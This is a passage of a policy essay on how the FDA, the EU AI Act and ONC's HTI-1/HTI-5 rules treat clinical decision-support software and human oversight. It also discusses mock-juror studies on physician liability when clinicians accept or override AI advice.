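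*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that urgency no longer counts against software under the third criterion but still does under the fourth. Software for urgent decisions remains a device because FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. FDA would not enforce device requirements against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would oversee it. An alert that detects sepsis is also a device.

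FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act quickly, citing a 2004 conference paper. Aubreville's more recent experiment supports this only partly, because time pressure appeared to make pathologists' automation-bias errors worse but not more frequent. The rule is still reasonable, since a clinician can't check an explanation she has no time to read.

### What the display must disclose

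To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling give:

- the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients
- the data the software needs, and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the groups of patients in whom its performance is untested or varies widely.

The software's output should also show relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as a missing test result. FDA advises developers to put the most useful information first and offer the rest on request. Developers may use another approach if it enables independent review.

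Whether FDA regulates software as a device can depend on what the software tells the doctor. In one FDA example, software reads a radiologist's written mammogram report and lists follow-up options. The decision isn't urgent and the software offers several options, but FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor can't see which data it used, whether its test data came from patients like hers, or which variables most influenced the list. The same algorithm might be exempt if the developer added this information.

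### Two imagined interfaces

The hypothetical insulin alert from the testing stages would probably be a medical device, but a screen that addresses a similar problem in planned clinic appointments could be exempt.

| | Clinic screen | Insulin alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Has had low blood sugar several times in recent months | May have low blood sugar tonight |
| Data used | Diagnosis, medications, separate laboratory results | The same |
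| Advice | Three ranked options: a lower dose, another type of insulin or a referral | A lower evening dose |
| Basis shown | The guideline, how this patient matches it, and a note that a kidney test is missing | "20% risk" |
| Time to review it | A planned appointment | A few hours at most, on a busy ward |
| Likely status | Exempt | Device |

Even if the developers of the insulin alert added two more options and a full explanation, FDA would probably still consider the decision too urgent. If the alert used readings from a continuous glucose monitor, it would also fail the first criterion, because FDA treats repeated readings as a pattern.

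The exemption depends on what the developer intends the screen to make possible, so it doesn't mean that the clinic screen is safer or more useful than the insulin alert. The alert might prevent more harm, and as a device it would at least face outside scrutiny. FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" but sets no minimum result.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law approaches the problem differently. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

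- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Under the EU AI Act, AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body, which covers most AI that informs diagnosis or treatment. Unlike in the United States, explaining its recommendations well doesn't exempt the software. Simple rules written entirely by people generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so many conventional drug alerts aren't covered.

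Article 14 of the EU AI Act seems difficult to reconcile with a hard stop that a high-risk AI system triggers and no clinician can override. It gives much less guidance on a screen that allows overrides but makes them slow. Making clinicians aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial were still misled by a language model's errors after training.

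These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the AI Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### The US disclosure rule and its removal

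A second US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the standards for certified EHRs. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

ONC's HTI-1 rule required EHR developers to disclose how predictive tools were built and tested. According to Duke's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from January 2025 the rule covered 31 items for AI products distributed by EHR vendors, including the tool's purpose, training data, performance and uses to avoid. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen, by drilling down or following a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

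ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes all these disclosure items and the related risk-management duties, effective December 28, 2026. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) expects many of the removed capabilities to depend on contracts and the market instead, and advises providers to review their agreements. A hospital that wants to know how a model performed in older patients should therefore require that information in its contract.

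According to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC's main reason was that developers said most clinical users engaged little with the information. This is plausible, but the developers also bore the cost of providing it. The labels could still have been useful even if clinicians rarely used them. A doctor has little reason to reopen a label for every patient, but a hospital committee might need it once, when deciding whether to buy the tool.

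### Do clinicians review advice because they can?

FDA's exemption and Article 14 are both based on the assumption that clinicians who can examine and reject advice will do so when it matters. The trial evidence doesn't support relying on this, since explanations didn't protect clinicians from a biased model in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

FDA still recommends that developers of exempt software describe how they built and tested it, so that clinicians can judge the advice for themselves. But ONC has dropped its requirement for labels with similar information because clinicians reportedly didn't look at them.

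Regulators can reasonably argue that reviewing every reminder and guideline lookup would delay useful tools for little gain in safety. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that the revised guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. Showing clinicians the basis for advice is also a sensible minimum, since they can't check reasons that the screen leaves out.

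Some critics argue that FDA still regulates too much. The four criteria in the statute don't mention urgency or require more than one recommendation, so FDA has arguably narrowed an exemption that Congress wrote more broadly. FDA defended some of these positions in January 2025, when it denied a petition, and loosened them a year later (The National Law Review, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, question the process, calling it unusual that FDA made such changes without seeking public comment.

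ONC's critics want more disclosure. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements in their current form, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed making the disclosures machine-readable and using them in continuous monitoring. This second proposal is a better answer to ONC's argument than defending the labels as something busy doctors would read, because a hospital could then compare the promised performance with its own results.

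### Whom do mock jurors blame?

If a patient sues, a US court generally asks whether the physician acted as a reasonably competent physician would have. Courts have published few decisions about injuries involving medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it, but showed no similar leniency toward physicians who rejected a recommendation of nonstandard care and gave standard care instead.

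Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| Participants who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist worked without AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
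| AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right. When the AI made the same mistake, they were not clearly more lenient than when there was no AI. Participants sided with the patient less often when they also learned the AI's error rate.

The participants read short summaries online. A real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so the percentages don't predict verdicts, but they suggest that dismissing an AI finding can look very bad in hindsight.

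### How fear of blame could distort overrides

Patients rarely sue over a correct override, because nothing goes wrong. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 200 AI findings in a year, 198 of them correctly. Only the two mistakes could lead to a lawsuit, and in both the file would show that the AI was right. If she followed the AI and ordered a scan for all 200 patients, she would protect herself legally but give 198 of them an unnecessary scan, over which few would sue. The Rhode Island experiment, in which radiologists ordered fewer unneeded scans when they believed the AI result would be deleted, is consistent with this explanation.

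Fear of blame could also make clinicians reject good advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that physicians are legally safest when they follow standard care, which encourages them to use AI only to confirm what they already planned. A doctor might then reject an unusual drug dose that would suit the patient better. The experiment by Tobia and colleagues suggests that jurors may not reward this caution as much as doctors expect.

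An interface could reduce both pressures by recording what the clinician saw and letting her add a short reason for disagreeing. The record should include the AI's error rate at the time, since she can much more easily defend dismissing a finding that is usually a false alarm. Once ONC's disclosure requirement ends, a hospital may have to negotiate for that figure or measure it itself.
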